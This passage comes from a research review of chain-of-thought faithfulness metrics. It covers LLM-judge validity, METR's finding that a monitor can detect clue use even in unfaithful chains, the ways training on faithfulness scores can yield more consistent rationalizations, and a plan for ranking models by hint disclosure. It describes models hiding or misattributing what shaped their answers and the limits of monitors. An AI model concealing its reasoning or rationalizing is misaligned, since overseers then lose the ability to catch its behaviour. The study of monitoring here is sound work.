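In Landesberg's terms, a judge has level validity if its calibrated ratings give the correct average for each system, and directional validity if its ratings correlate strongly enough with quality among the answers to a single prompt. Errors on single answers can cancel out over thousands of prompts, so a judge can have level validity without directional validity. A judge could also order every set of answers perfectly and still rate them all 20 points too high. Calibration can fix that, but it can't improve the choice of answer if it preserves the order of the ratings.

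This sense of "directional" is narrower than the usual one, which is whether a metric points the right way. For example, KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order, and a test of answers to the same prompt might not have revealed that.

Part of the problem was that the judge gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, recovery on a set of matched pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But recovery fell in a stricter test where judges compared all four responses in pairs, from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. When rating responses separately, GPT-5 also did far better on those 40 prompts than in the main test, so recovery depends heavily on the test set.

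Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses. A more capable judge, GPT-5.2, recovered 69.4% on a sample of 500 prompts without the unhelpful responses, so LLM judges don't always select poorly.

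These judges rated quality, and a faithfulness metric could behave differently. Comparing chains of thought for the same question holds its difficulty constant. A step-removal score that is low whenever a model could answer without a chain of thought might therefore be better at choosing among chains for one question than at comparing chains from different questions. But chains for the same question may also score so similarly that the choice is mostly noise.

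### Catching a behavior without full faithfulness

Someone who reads transcripts to catch bad behavior needs the chain of thought to reveal that behavior, which it can do without being fully faithful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model needs for complicated tasks, so planning something complicated should leave traces there.

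To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model could almost never solve it when asked to answer immediately.

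METR used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the chain must contain a statement that the model used a clue. Under the relaxed one, it can instead show every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and later writes the question of what 16 plus 7 is. This chain fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the numbers, but passes the relaxed one.

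Models often failed the strict test, even with complex clues. Among 21,272 chains for clues that required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test, and in those the model may have solved the problem without the clue. However, the reviewers read only the chains that an LLM judge had marked unfaithful, so they could correct its false positives but not find unfaithful chains it had missed.

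METR then asked OpenAI's o3 to detect clue use from the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, without showing it the clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, even though the chains for those clues were often unfaithful.

This is good evidence that an unfaithful chain can still be informative, but the test was probably easier than real monitoring. The prompt told the models to use the clues. The clue-using chains also came from problems the models couldn't solve, while the others came from problems they could solve at least some of the time. The detector might therefore have relied partly on signs that the model couldn't solve the problem, rather than signs that it had used a clue. METR acknowledges that the two sets of prompts differ.

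The false-alarm rate matters more when the behavior is rare. If the model used a clue in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, a detector with these error rates would correctly flag about 99 of every 100,000 transcripts and wrongly flag about 3,800, so only about 1 flag in 39 would be correct. METR notes that its error rates may be too high for some real uses.

A metric meant to support monitoring should be validated against whether the model engaged in the behavior, which researchers can control by supplying or withholding a clue. For a metric meant to show that a model is open about its reasons, a better criterion is whether the model acknowledges what influenced its answer. METR's argument holds whether or not omitting a hint counts as unfaithful, since even a deceptive chain of thought can give a monitor enough information to detect the behavior.

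METR limits its argument to behavior that requires complicated reasoning. A simple bias, such as favoring job applicants of one sex, may not show up in the chain of thought, so auditing for it still requires testing whether the model discloses it.

### Training on the metric

A metric that works on existing chains may stop working once it becomes a training target. Training favors any change that raises the score, and there may be easier ways to raise it than better reasoning.

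In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on one faithfulness metric improves scores on others. They had three small models write several chains of thought for each question and scored the chains with one metric. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured the result with other metrics.

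Four of the training metrics (Early Answering, Adding Mistakes, Filler Tokens and Paraphrasing) edit the text of the chain and are called contextual. The fifth, called parametric, is based on unlearning steps, as FUR is. The table combines the results for science and logic questions.

| Training metric | Measured with | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Parametric | 40 of 48 |
| Parametric | Contextual | 47 of 55 |
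| Contextual | A different contextual metric | 96 of 144 |

About half the cases would improve if the scores moved at random. The improvements were usually small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training across all metrics, most of which range from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the contextual metrics measure different things and that the parametric one is the more reliable training target.

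The clearest conflict was between Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing, where training on the first worsened the score on the second in 8 of 12 cases. Paraphrasing is the only one of the five training metrics that rewards a model for keeping its answer. If training made a model easier to sway, the other four scores would rise together, and their agreement would not be evidence of faithfulness. A combination of two trained models fits this pattern. Its Early Answering and Filler Tokens scores rose from 0.12 and 0.15 to 0.38, while its Paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of zero. Sun and colleagues state that they tested whether the metrics agree and did not try to establish whether any of them is valid.

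Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does include an example of a score rising without the reasoning getting better. A model was asked what would stop a car quickest. Its reasoning was that dry brake pads give the most friction, but its answer was wet pads. After training, the answer was still wet pads, but the reasoning was now that water increases friction. The Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supports the answer, but it could equally be a more consistent rationalization.

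The thesis also cites evidence that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can change the parametric metric's score substantially, which is a reason to doubt the metric. Before using it as a training target, researchers should compare the effect on the score of unlearning a real step with that of unlearning text of the same length that is unrelated to the question.

A stronger test of a training target measures something that the training did not reward. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce a score equal to the log-probability of the answer after the original chain of reasoning, minus its average log-probability after the same steps in shuffled orders. They used the score to give extra reward to some correct answers when training a small model on logic puzzles and games, then ran this kind of test by measuring how often the model acknowledged hints. It did so in 34.0% of cases,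 compared with 20.2% for the best competing training method.

Other metrics did worse than the shuffling score as rewards. The untrained model solved 37.0% of problems on five unfamiliar tasks, and training on correct answers alone raised this to 41.8%. Adding Early Answering as a reward lowered accuracy to 34.2%, while adding the shuffling score instead raised it to 46.8%. Yu and colleagues report that the older metrics encouraged less informative chains and less self-correction.

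The hint test is better evidence than agreement between similar metrics, although it still relies on an LLM judge and doesn't show why disclosure improved. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the shuffling score, so a high score means the original model's answer would depend on the order of the steps, but the trained model might rely on the steps less.

Differences between training methods can also be due to chance. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. In one version, they gave correct decisions a bonus if finishing the reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short. The model scored 0.549 for decision quality with the bonus, 0.520 without it and 0.536 before training. These differences were no larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds, so comparing one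 run of each method would not have shown that the bonus had an effect.

### A plan for ranking models by hint disclosure

Suppose researchers want to rank ten models from different families by how often they disclose hints, using a metric based on each model's activations.

Before collecting any data, they write down that a higher average score should go with more disclosure, and that the metric passes only if the correlation between the two rankings is at least +0.56. A correlation of −0.9 would therefore fail. With ten models, an unrelated metric would pass about one time in 20.

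They next need cases in which the hint determined the answer. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without hints, the model, on its second run, correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had first got wrong, so a switch to the right answer may not be due to a hint. The researchers therefore use questions with numerical answers and sample each one many times with and without the hint. For each model, they keep the questions on which it almost never gives the hinted answer without the hint but nearly always gives it with the hint.

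Half the hints are correct and half are wrong, and the researchers analyze the two halves separately. Suppose the metric averages 0.7 on correct answers and 0.4 on wrong ones, regardless of what the chains disclose. If 80% of one model's remaining cases have correct answers and 40% of another's do, their averages will be 0.64 and 0.52. Weighting correct and wrong answers equally makes both averages 0.55, which removes the false difference.

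The runs without hints are a null baseline because there was nothing to disclose. If the metric ranks the models just as well on those runs, it is probably responding to some general difference between them, such as the length of their chains. It might still predict disclosure among these ten models, but the researchers couldn't claim that it measures disclosure.

To create the gold labels, two people read a random sample of each model's chains and mark whether each chain gives the hint as a reason for the answer. They do not know the metric's scores or which model produced each chain.

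The researchers may want an LLM judge to label the remaining chains. They then need its error rates for each model separately, because differences in those rates can reverse a ranking. If the judge's sensitivity is about 0.8, the number of disclosing chains needed to estimate it to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

These 246 chains must all be truly faithful, which here means that they disclose the hint. If a model discloses 60% of its hints, people will have to label about 410 random chains to find 246 that do. If it discloses 20%, they will have to label about 1,230. The chains in the sample that don't disclose the hint are used to estimate specificity.

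With 410 gold labels, a model's disclosure rate can be estimated to within 5 points without a judge. Ranking ten models once therefore takes less work if about 400 chains from each are labeled and no judge is used. Estimating the judge's error rates is worthwhile if the judge will then label many more chains from the same models. Even with 400 gold labels per model, the order of two models would be uncertain if their disclosure rates were less than about 7 points apart, which limits the correlation that even a perfect metric could be expected to reach.
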